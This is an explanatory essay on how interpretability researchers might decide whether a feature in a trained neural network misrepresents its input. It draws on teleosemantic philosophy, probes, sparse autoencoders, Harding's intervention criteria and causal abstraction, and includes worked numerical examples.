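# When a feature in a trained neural network misrepresents its input

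## Why correlation alone cannot show that a feature is wrong

A feature is a part of a trained neural network's internal state whose activation varies with some property of the input. It may be a single artificial neuron, a direction across many neurons, or an element of a "dictionary" that a separate model has learned from the network's activations. Researchers give features names such as "curve", "dog head" and "Golden Gate Bridge", after the inputs that activate them. Sometimes a feature activates on an input that its name does not fit. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) discusses a language model's "coffee" feature that activates on coffins.

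When a feature named "coffee" fires on a coffin, the feature may mean coffee and be wrong about the coffin, or its meaning may always have been broader than its name, in which case only the name is wrong. Philosophers have debated the same choice for brain states since the 1980s. Teleosemantic theories are attempts to settle it by identifying which effect of a state explains why a selection process kept that state.

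### Features, layers and training

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014, makes a convenient example, because Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, went through many of its neurons one at a time. The network takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers and returns a probability for each of a thousand categories. Between the two lie layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of activations in the layer before it, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero:

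a_j = max(0, Σ_i w_ij a_i + b_j)

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i in the earlier layer, w_ij is the weight on its connection to neuron j, and b_j is the constant. A neuron "fires" when the result is above zero. Olah and colleagues found neurons in early layers that fire on edges and curves, and neurons in later layers that fire on floppy ears and wheels. A neuron for dog heads takes input from earlier neurons for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

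The network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. For each training photograph, a program computes a loss by comparing the network's probabilities with the label a person attached. The loss is typically −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct category, so it is near zero when p is near one and grows as p falls. The program then calculates how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Repeating this over a great many photographs produces the trained network.

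Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, stress that InceptionV1 developed curve detectors even though training scored it only on categories far removed from curves. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, make the general point that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. If a classifier returns "horse" for a photograph labeled "cow", the output is wrong by the label. A neuron in a middle layer has no such label, so the standard for judging it has to come from somewhere else.

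The word "feature" has two meanings, which can hide the difficulty. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers use it for neurons, directions and parts of circuits, which are all inside the model. But Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it often also means a property of the input, such as being a curve. Philosophers distinguish the two as vehicle and content. It helps to reserve "feature" for the internal state, the vehicle. Its content is then the condition that it represents the input as meeting, which determines when the feature is right. A feature with the content *horse* is wrong if it fires on a cow or fails to fire on a horse.

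### The disjunction problem

Suppose a feature in a network usually fires on horses but also fires on a photograph of a cow at night. The alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen discuss this case in their dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (2025). The natural description is that the feature means *horse* and the network has mistaken the cow for one. Wentworth argues that the usual methods of interpretability research cannot reach this description, because they look for the property that best matches the feature's activity. Here that property is *horse or cow at night*, which the photograph fits, so these methods would not identify a mistake.

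Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If a feature fires on all horses, on all cows at night and on nothing else, its mutual information with *horse or cow at night* equals its own entropy, the highest value any property could reach. Its mutual information with *horse* is lower because it also fires on cows at night. A method that selects the property with the best fit will therefore select the disjunction. The same problem arises when the feature fails to fire. If it doesn't fire on horses in fog, the property *horse, but not in fog* fits better than *horse*.

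Adding causation to the correlation does not help, because the cow did cause the firing. Philosophers met the same obstacle, now called the disjunction problem, when they tried to explain mental content by the causes of mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces it to Jerry Fodor's work of 1984. Robert Cummins writes in the chapter *Covariance II* that "misrepresentation is always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content." In his example, a cat causes someone's "dog" symbol to occur. For this to be an error, the symbol must mean *dog*. But on a causal theory the symbol means whatever reliably causes it, and a cat has just caused it, so the theorist has a better reason to revise the meaning than to report a mistake.

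How often a cause occurs does not settle whether the feature is wrong when it responds to that cause, so the cat cannot be dismissed just because it was a rare cause. For one curve neuron in InceptionV1, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. Weighting each level of activation by how often it occurs, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that curves and imperfect curves supply 55 percent of the neuron's expected activation. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images on which the neuron misfires. Some of it was certainly labelling error, because when they traced which earlier neurons had driven the firing, they found faint curves that Cammarata had missed in many of the supposedly unrelated images. But calling the remaining activations misfires already assumes that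 the neuron means *curve*.

Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that all three share, so they classed the neuron as polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, rather than concluding that it mistakes cars for cats. They are probably right, but the pattern of firing does not establish it because, as Wentworth observes, a feature that is only sometimes wrong would also look polysemantic.

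Frequency also gives the wrong answer when error is systematic. Cummins imagines someone who always mistakes shrews for mice. Shrews cause this person's "mouse" symbol as reliably as mice do, yet the symbol is wrong every time a shrew causes it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related case, an animal's internal alarm for predators. Fleeing from nothing does little harm and failing to flee can be fatal, so an alarm that is usually false may serve the animal well. If we took the alarm's meaning from its most common cause, we would wrongly conclude that it means *no predator*.

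Preferring the shorter label does not help either. *Horse* is a simpler description than *horse or cow at night*, but the cat-and-car neuron suggests that the more complicated description is sometimes the accurate one.

A more promising repair uses only evidence from good conditions. In daylight, at a sensible distance, only horses activate the feature, so on this view it means *horse*. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of causal theories reports two objections that Fodor raised. First, the restricted evidence fits *horse in daylight* just as well as it fits *horse*. Second, even if the feature does mean *horse* in daylight, we need a further argument to show that it still means *horse* after dark, when the suspected errors occur. The choice of conditions can also be circular. A researcher who calls daylight "good" because cows don't activate the feature then has already assumed that activating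 on cows is an error, which is what the evidence was supposed to show.

Baker and colleagues give perhaps the clearest example of an error that correlation misses. Someone puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image, and reaches to the left for an object that is on the right. A natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where the object is. Flipping an image destroys no information, so the statistical dependence between the internal state and the scene is as strong with the glasses as without them. A measure of that dependence therefore cannot detect the error.

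This problem also arises outside philosophers' examples. Large language models yield millions of features, too many for people to label, so researchers have other language models write the labels. Ronge and colleagues describe the usual procedure. One model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on new passages, and the correlation between predicted and actual activation is the description's score. By that measure, "coffee or coffins" will score higher than "coffee" if coffins activate the feature, whether or not the coffins are errors. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a description as a hypothesis to test on hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble the described property but lack it. This is good practice, but when a feature fires on a hard negative,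 the test shows only that the feature and the label disagree, not which one is wrong. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) reach the same conclusion about methods that compare the internal geometry of whole models, because covariance cannot distinguish correct representation from error.

### Function as a standard

To count the cow as a mistake, we need something other than the full list of inputs that activate the feature to determine its content. Petersen takes a suggestion from the teleosemantic tradition, particularly the philosopher Ruth Millikan, and starts with the example of the heart. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive and so explains why hearts exist. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the noise is a by-product. A heart that stops still has that function. It is still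 supposed to pump, so it counts as a failing heart rather than another kind of organ.

On this notion of function, a part's history sets the standard for its present behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) contrasts this with a thinner notion, on which a part's function is some of what it is now disposed to do. On the thinner notion, a heart that cannot pump does not have pumping as its function, so its failure to pump is not a malfunction. The encyclopedia adds that the historical standard is descriptive. The fact that hearts have a function does not by itself oblige anyone to restart one, and saying that a feature has misfired likewise only compares it with its history.

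Fred Dretske's theory, described in the same entry, extends this idea to content. Dretske began with indication: a state indicates a condition only if, given suitable background conditions, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. False indication is therefore impossible. He then proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A state can fail to perform its function, so it can misrepresent. For the horse feature, the claim would be that training shaped it to fire on horses, and that it has this function even when it fires on a cow at night. It is a further question whether training gives features selected-effect functions, the philosophical term for functions like the heart's.

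A commenter on the dialogue rejects the proposal and would call the firing mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. This view usefully considers what the network does with the feature. But the later states that carry the predictions need contents of their own before anyone can call the predictions bad, and the disjunction problem applies to those contents too. In a classifier, this regress ends only at the output, where there are labels, and the labels are part of the training history that the functional account already relies on.

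### Three verdicts

An unexpected firing can be interpreted in three ways. If the feature's content is *horse* and a cow activates it, the feature misrepresents the cow. Misrepresentation can help explain a network's errors. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a hypothetical network that compares facial expressions and almost follows the right algorithm. Where it fails, one part of it misrepresents two inputs as the same, which may help explain why the network gives the wrong answer.

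The feature's response to the cow counts as coverage if its content included the cow from the start. That content might be a true disjunction, or a single broad property the researcher had not considered, such as having a horse-like outline in poor light. Coverage is possible even in a network that never confuses the two animals. Another commenter on the dialogue notes that a network could recognise objects perfectly using components that each respond to an absurd assortment of things, if it had enough of them in the right arrangement.

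The feature's training history may also fit two contents equally well, in which case its content is indeterminate on this point. If no cows at night appeared in training, for example, then training selected neither for nor against firing on them. One reader asked Wentworth and Petersen whether the result is a broken horse detector or a working detector of horses and of cows at night, and doubted that past selection could settle the question.

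If we use a feature's label to predict the network's behaviour, our predictions depend on whether we count its response to the cow as an error. If it is an error, the label "horse" stands, the later layers should treat the cow as a horse, and switching the feature off for that photograph should improve the output. If the feature's content includes the cow, the label has to change, and switching the feature off may make the output worse.

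To decide whether a feature misrepresents its input, an investigator must first locate the feature and check that the odd firing belongs to the network, not to the method that found the feature. The investigator then alters the feature's activation to see how later layers use it, and examines the training history to learn which of the feature's effects explain why training kept it. Those effects are the feature's function, which determines what the feature represents. Only then can the investigator judge whether it misrepresents the cow. The same procedure must also handle harder cases: images altered slightly to change the output, inputs unlike anything in training, properties that merely accompanied the right answer in training, and agents that learned from reward instead of labels.

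## Locating the feature and testing what happens when it is corrected

Researchers seldom observe a network's features directly. They usually train a second, smaller model on the network's activations and study what it detects. The main models used for this are probes and sparse autoencoders. Both can introduce errors of their own, so when a feature seems to fire unexpectedly or fails to fire when expected, the error may be in the second model rather than the network.

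### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes in a network's activations at one layer and predicts a property of the input. To build one for horses, a researcher runs labelled photographs through the network, records the activation vector h for each, and fits a function g so that g(h) gives a high probability to "horse" when the photograph contains a horse. The network's own weights stay fixed. Many probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. These weights define a direction in the space of activations, which the researcher can treat as a candidate feature.

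That direction may track something other than the property the researcher intended. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a large language model registers a sentence as true. The training sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none contained the word "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even after some training on other negated sentences. Someone who trusted the original probe might have concluded that the model misrepresents "Paris is not the capital of France". More likely, the probe had found a property that coincided with truth in sentences without negation, in which case the error is in the probe.

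### Sparse autoencoders and absorption

A probe requires the researcher to name a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions from the activations, on the theory that a network can store more properties than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap (superposition). Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a longer list f, with one number for each dictionary element, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from f:

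f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets negative values to zero, and the columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ, typically with a penalty on the total activation in f that keeps most elements at zero on any one input. Researchers hope that each element will then activate for only one property that people can understand.

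The same penalty can also keep an element from firing when it should. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Chanin and colleagues examined element 6510, which fires on most words that begin with S. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word and another element, number 1085, fires on it instead. Element 6510's failure to fire therefore looks like a misrepresentation only when that element is considered alone. The direction of element 1085 overlaps slightly with the direction that a linear probe finds for "starts with S". The overlap is only about a fifth as large as for element 6510, but element 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of first-letter information.

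To check that the model relied on this component, Chanin and colleagues set element 1085 to zero and measured how far the score of the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. Zeroing this element had a much larger effect than zeroing any other. When they then removed only the "starts with S" component from element 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The first-letter information was in the activations and the model used it, but the dictionary had assigned it to a narrower element. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

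The penalty favours this because it lowers the total activation needed for the same reconstruction. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" correspond to perpendicular directions, that the activation vector for the word "short" is the sum of one unit of each, and that every dictionary direction has length one. A dictionary with a separate element for each direction must use both to reconstruct this vector, for a total activation of 2. If the "short" element instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the vector alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.41.

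Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, more general one, the element for the general feature stopped firing whenever the narrower feature was present. They also found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases in which several narrow elements absorb the general feature together or the general element still fires weakly.

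Later work treats absorption as a standard fault to check for. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes an element that fires on 95 percent of tokens beginning with S and misses an arbitrary 5 percent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of an element for numerical quantities that stops firing on dates and percentages once those have their own elements. It also describes dictionaries with separate elements for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even though the model's behaviour may depend on that broader category.

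Unwanted firings can also be artefacts. Chanin and colleagues found that dictionaries which let many elements fire at once tend to learn first-letter elements that fire on most of the right words but also on many wrong ones. Similarly, a "horse" element might fire on a cow at night only because the researcher chose a setting that lets many elements fire at once.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the mismatch between dictionaries and networks goes well beyond absorption. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built synthetic activations from known features. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 percent of the variance in the activations. On real activations, the researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation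 patterns they constrained to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders can function alike without reproducing the same features.

This is a particular problem for theories that derive content from selection, because one training process shaped the network and another, with its own penalty, shaped the dictionary. Element 6510 does not fire on "short" because of the second process, so its failure to fire is not evidence about what the network's training selected for. A researcher whose "horse" element fires on a cow at night should check whether a linear probe on the raw activations and dictionaries of other sizes give the same result, and whether changing the activation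 along that direction changes the output. None of these checks is conclusive alone, and even the partly random dictionaries did well at causal editing.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Even if the odd firing survives these checks, the later part of the network, its consumer, might not use the information that a probe extracts. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria that connect a network's activations to what the consumer does with them. A pattern of activations represents a property if it bears information about the property (Information), the network uses that information to perform a task (Use), and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property (Misrepresentation). Harding takes these criteria from existing theories of representation and presents them so that defenders of different theories can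 adapt them.

Her set-up divides the network at one layer. The part before it maps an input s to an activation vector h(s), and the part after it, the consumer, turns h(s) into an output. The task consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. A property Z has several possible labels, such as "noun" and "verb", and each input has a true distribution p_Z(s) over them, which usually puts all the probability on one label.

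Information is a matter of mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

The entropy of a distribution p, H = −Σ p log p, measures uncertainty. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label Z without the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so an expected loss below H(Z) means that the activations carry information about the label. For example, if half the words in a task are nouns and half are verbs, H(Z) is 1 bit, and an expected loss of 0.3 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about the part of speech.

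To test for Use and Misrepresentation, the investigator must edit the activation and observe the output. Nobody knows how the consumer decodes h(s), so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for that decoding. She requires each condition on an edit to hold for every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the consumer's decoding. She suggests admitting only linear probes that are no larger than necessary, but treats both restrictions as open to revision.

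Write e(h(s)) for the edited activation. An edit meets the *ablate* condition for Z if it makes the probes less certain about Z:

H(g_Z(e(h(s)))) > H(g_Z(h(s)))

It meets the *control* condition for some other property Y if it leaves the probes for Y almost unchanged:

D_KL(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(e(h(s)))) ≈ 0

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) measures how far a distribution q departs from p, and is zero when they are identical. An edit meets the *modify* condition for a target distribution q_Z(s) if it brings the probes closer to that target:

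D_KL(q_Z(s) ‖ g_Z(e(h(s)))) < D_KL(q_Z(s) ‖ g_Z(h(s)))

A *correct* intervention uses the true distribution as its target and leaves everything else alone. It must satisfy

D_KL(p_Z(s) ‖ g_Z(e(h(s)))) < D_KL(p_Z(s) ‖ g_Z(h(s)))

and also meet the control condition for every property other than Z.

The test for Use is to ablate the information about Z, under the same control condition, and see whether the output gets worse in an expected way. Harding gives an example from one of her referees. A language model has to continue "the man with the children", and assigns 99 percent probability to "is" and 1 percent to "are". If it assigns 50 percent to each after the information about singular and plural is ablated, it was using that information. If it instead assigns 99 percent to "was" and 1 percent to "were", its output may well be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural. Harding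 would take this as evidence that the edit had disturbed some other property.

Similarly, she defines the activation h(s) as misrepresenting Z if and only if a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way. An activation pattern that carries no information about Z does not count as misrepresenting it, because it does not represent Z at all.

### The "waltzes" example

Harding imagines that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, has been trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and that it wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher in the example proposes that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes", when it is a noun. Harding gives no figures, so the probabilities in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

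| Invented figures | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for "waltzes": noun | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Probe for "waltzes": verb | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Probe for "waltzes": other | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Divergence from the true label | 2.74 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Probe for "danced": verb | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| BERT's probability of "grammatical" | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The true distribution puts all its probability on "noun", so the divergence is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to "noun". It falls from 2.74 to 0.15 bits, as a correct intervention requires. The output of the probe for "danced" barely changes. If that probe's only other label is "not a verb", the divergence between its outputs before and after the intervention is about 0.001 bits, so the intervention meets the control condition for that property. BERT now accepts the sentence, which is the improvement the researcher's explanation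 predicts. If the other probes give the same result, the original activation misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb.

Other outcomes would have counted against the explanation. If the probability of "grammatical" had stayed at 0.20, the consumer might not have been relying on this activation for the part of speech, whatever the probe found there. If the probe's output for "danced" had switched from verb to noun, the edit might have improved the output by changing how the consumer processed "danced" instead of the intended word.

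### Making the correction in practice

No existing method performs a correct intervention perfectly. The simplest approximation is to copy in the activation from another input, such as a sentence in which BERT handles "waltzes" properly. Harding points out that this assumes the copied activation is not itself a misrepresentation, which the test is supposed to establish. It also shows what happens when the component is in the state that a different sentence produced, while the investigator wants to know what would have happened if it had represented the original sentence correctly.

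Another method, iterative null space projection, trains a linear probe for Z, deletes the directions the probe uses, and repeats until new linear probes can't detect Z. This approximates the ablate intervention, but it can leave behind information about Z that a non-linear probe would detect. It can also damage information about other properties whose directions overlap with the deleted ones.

The closest approximation to a correct intervention moves the activation a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the probe's error:

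h ← h − α ∇_h L(p_Z(s), g_Z(h))

Here L is the probe's cross-entropy loss and α is the size of the step. Nothing in this rule protects other properties. Harding therefore suggests adding a penalty for each property Y that the edit ought to leave alone, where h₀ is the activation before any editing and λ_Y is the weight the investigator gives to Y:

L(p_Z(s), g_Z(h)) + Σ_Y λ_Y L(g_Y(h₀), g_Y(h))

An investigator can list only finitely many properties to protect, and some will be hard to separate from Z. If every edit that changes what the probes detect about horses also changes what they detect about horse-like outlines, the investigator cannot tell from the test which of the two the activation represents. Harding accepts that when properties are correlated in this way in the training data, there may be no fact about which one the activation represents. Edits to features in early layers are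 also hard to assess, because later layers may compensate for an edit before it affects the output. Harding suggests looking at the edit's effect on the next layer's predictions.

### Objections to the third criterion

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps close versions of Information and Use but drops Misrepresentation. Harding included it because misrepresentation helps to explain failure, just as representation helps to explain success. Yetman replies that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything without the algorithm that uses the representation. For example, a driver who has an accurate map of Toronto but always holds it misaligned with the compass will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is wrong about everything except the highways does perfectly well by staying on them.

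These examples expose a weakness in Harding's definition. Suppose a feature is wrong and a later layer contains an opposite fault that cancels it. Correcting only the feature will then make the output worse, so the definition implies that the original activation was not a misrepresentation. Harding writes that misrepresentation typically, though not always, harms performance, but her "if and only if" rules out the exceptions. A correction that fails to help is therefore weak evidence that the feature was right. The examples still involve misrepresentation, however, because even Yetman describes the second map as depicting most of Toronto incorrectly.

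Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto explains a person's ability to get from any point in the city to any other, and Yetman asks that a network's state similarly support behaviour related to the property it represents across a range of tasks and conditions. This is good practical advice. If correcting a horse feature improves a network's captions, counts and answers to questions about horses, the evidence that the feature was in error is much stronger than if the correction fixed only one classification. But each task still needs its own measure of good output.

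Herrmann and Levinstein have a milder complaint about Harding's third criterion. They propose that to count as a belief, a state in a language model should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. They call the third criterion redundant for this purpose, because any representation of truth can go wrong by assigning a claim the wrong truth value. That seems right for belief, where the content is settled before the test begins, but the content of the horse feature is still in dispute.

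### Matching a network to an algorithm

Harding, Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard later developed a version of the test that considers the whole network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, they ask when a network implements an algorithm whose intermediate steps have clear meanings. Their main example is a task with two shapes and two faces, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm sets a variable B₁ to 1 if the shapes match and B₂ to 1 if the faces match, then answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

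In a toy network from the same paper, a pair of neurons represents B₂. One neuron computes max(0, x₃ − x₄) and the other computes max(0, x₄ − x₃), where x₃ and x₄ are the numbers that encode the two faces. Both neurons are zero when the faces match, and exactly one is positive when they differ, so equality between the two neurons corresponds to B₂ = 1.

To test the correspondence, a researcher runs the network on one input and copies in activations from another. Suppose the shapes match and the faces differ, so that the right answer is "no". The researcher replaces the activations of the two face neurons with those from an input in which the faces match. In the algorithm, this amounts to changing B₂ from 0 to 1, which changes the answer to "yes". The network's answer should change too. In general the requirement is

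τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L_i is the network after an intervention i, H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the corresponding intervention, and τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. When the equation holds for all the relevant interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the toy one. For a network trained on this kind of task, researchers found the match only after rotating the space of activations, because the variables did not correspond to separate groups of neurons.

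The hypothetical network that compares facial expressions follows the simple algorithm except on one pair of differing faces, which one of its intermediate states seems to misrepresent as the same. But a rival algorithm, whose second step returns 1 for matching faces and also for that one mismatched pair, fits the network perfectly. If we describe the network by the rival algorithm, the intermediate state is working as it should. This is the disjunction problem again, applied to whole algorithms instead of single properties. On the paper's own definition, the network implements the rival algorithm and only approximates the simple one. To say that the state misrepresents the faces, we therefore have to prefer the algorithm that fits less well.

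Geiger, Harding and Icard base that preference mainly on prediction. People usually want an explanation that extends beyond the cases they have observed. If a child solves the task by the simple algorithm and can tell up arrows from down arrows, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. An exception for one pair of faces doesn't help us predict what happens with arrows. This is a better reason than simplicity alone, because an investigator can check it by trying the new inputs. But successful predictions about arrows show only that the simple algorithm predicts the network's behaviour well on other inputs, not that the network was supposed to follow it on the odd pair of faces.

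### Why the mapping needs limits

The comparison also depends on which translations between network and algorithm we allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the translation, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
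- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Each layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is important because if a layer still contains everything about the input, a complicated enough translation can compute the algorithm's intermediate values from that layer, even if the network never computes them.

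Their experiments drop the last assumption. They gave language models from the Pythia family sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. The researchers measured how often the model's output after an intervention agreed with the algorithm's. With a flexible non-linear translation, agreement reached 100 percent even for models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task. One model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer translation gave near-perfect agreement at every stage of its training.

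Linear translations, by contrast, came close to full agreement only once the model had finished training, and their agreement rose along with the model's ability, which is some reason to trust them. But Sutter and colleagues point out that some networks appear to encode some properties non-linearly, and that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated a translation may be. Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn the task on its own, and they never settled it. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the result as a fact about bare implementation, but reply that good explanations need more than implementation. They expect a match to predict new behaviour only when it relies on states "native to how the system works".

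The gerrymandered algorithm gives the same outputs as the network, including the wrong one. If we take those outputs as the task, and the theorem's other assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees a perfect match for this algorithm and every other one with the same outputs. The simple algorithm gives a different output on the odd pair, so it cannot match perfectly. So an investigator who looks only for the best fit, with no limit on the translation, will always find a description on which the network makes no mistakes.

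### What the investigator has to supply

Harding's test has a similar limitation, which is easiest to see in the case of the cow at night. Suppose an investigator chooses *horse* as the property. The true label for the photograph is "not a horse", but the probes give a high probability to "horse". A correct intervention moves the probes' outputs toward "not a horse", and the classifier's output changes from "horse" to "cow". This result meets the test's criterion for misrepresentation.

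Suppose the investigator instead chooses *horse or cow at night*. The photograph has this property, and the probes already assign it a probability near 1. The divergence from the true label is close to zero, so there is almost nothing to correct, and no reason to expect that raising the probability slightly would change the output to "cow". The test therefore detects no misrepresentation. Only the named property has changed; the photograph, the network and the activations are the same as before.

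The improvement under *horse* is still evidence against the form of coverage in which later layers use other features to tell the two animals apart.

But whether an edit counts as an improvement depends on how good output is measured. Suppose the same feature belongs to a network that opens a farm gate for livestock and should respond the same way to horses and cows. Switching the feature off for the cow at night would keep the gate shut when it should open, so the edit that repaired the classifier would harm this network. Harding says explicitly that she stipulates the task and its measure, and that her criteria do little to settle which of several contents a state has. The network's training history is the obvious place to look for a measure that doesn't come from the investigator's choice.

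## Establishing what training selected the feature for

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) defines successful output by a network's training. On this account, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of the same kind helped in the past to create or reinforce the behaviour that now produces them. So a network trained to open a farm gate for livestock and one trained to tell horses from cows have different measures of success, whatever the investigator would prefer.

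To judge a single feature rather than the network's output, we need to know which of the feature's effects explain why it is there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of teleological theories think that functions come from natural selection or a similar process. The question is then whether gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, is similar enough. Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that it is, because training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. His example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If a pattern of activation in AlexNet accompanies photographs of pandas, training will tend to preserve weights that let this pattern produce the output "panda", and it preserves them because the pattern accompanies pandas.

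### How credit reaches a single feature

At each step, gradient descent changes every weight w by the rule

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight grew, hence the minus sign. *The New Associationism* (2026) describes backpropagation as an efficient way to compute these derivatives for all the weights at once.

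Backpropagation starts at the loss and works backwards by the chain rule. Let δ_j stand for ∂L/∂a_j, the effect on the loss of a small increase in the activation of neuron j. If neuron j passes its activation to neurons k in the next layer, then

δ_j = Σ_k w_jk g_k δ_k

where g_k is 1 if neuron k is firing and 0 if it isn't. For a weight from an earlier neuron i to neuron j, the derivative is

∂L/∂w_ij = δ_j g_j a_i

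An input changes the weight from neuron i to neuron j only if neuron i was active, neuron j fired, and that firing affected the loss through later layers. Researchers call this credit assignment. For a feature that is a direction across many neurons, the corresponding signal is the component of the gradient along that direction.

A very small classifier shows how this can strengthen one feature and leave another as a by-product. It has three features, which respond to horses, cows and fences. Each feature's activation is an incoming weight w multiplied by the strength x of the matching pattern in the photograph, and an outgoing weight v connects the feature to a score:

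z = v_H a_H + v_C a_C + v_F a_F

The probability of "horse" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). All incoming weights start at 1, and the outgoing weights start at 0.4 for horses, −0.4 for cows and 0 for fences. The training set has two photographs, one of a horse beside a fence and one of a cow beside a fence. Every pattern present in a photograph has strength 1. The classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.60 for the first photograph and 0.40 for the second. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is p − 1 when the label is "horse" and p when it is "cow", so it is −0.40 for the first photograph and 0.40 for the second. With η = 1, one step over both photographs has the following effects.

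| Weight | Before | Change from the horse photograph | Change from the cow photograph | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse feature, incoming | 1.00 | +0.16 | 0 | 1.16 |
| Horse feature, outgoing | 0.40 | +0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Fence feature, incoming | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fence feature, outgoing | 0 | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |

For the horse feature's incoming weight, the chain rule multiplies −0.40 (the effect of the score on the loss) by 0.4 (the outgoing weight) and by 1 (the strength of the horse pattern). The result is −0.16, so the weight rises by 0.16. After the step, the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.72 for the first photograph.

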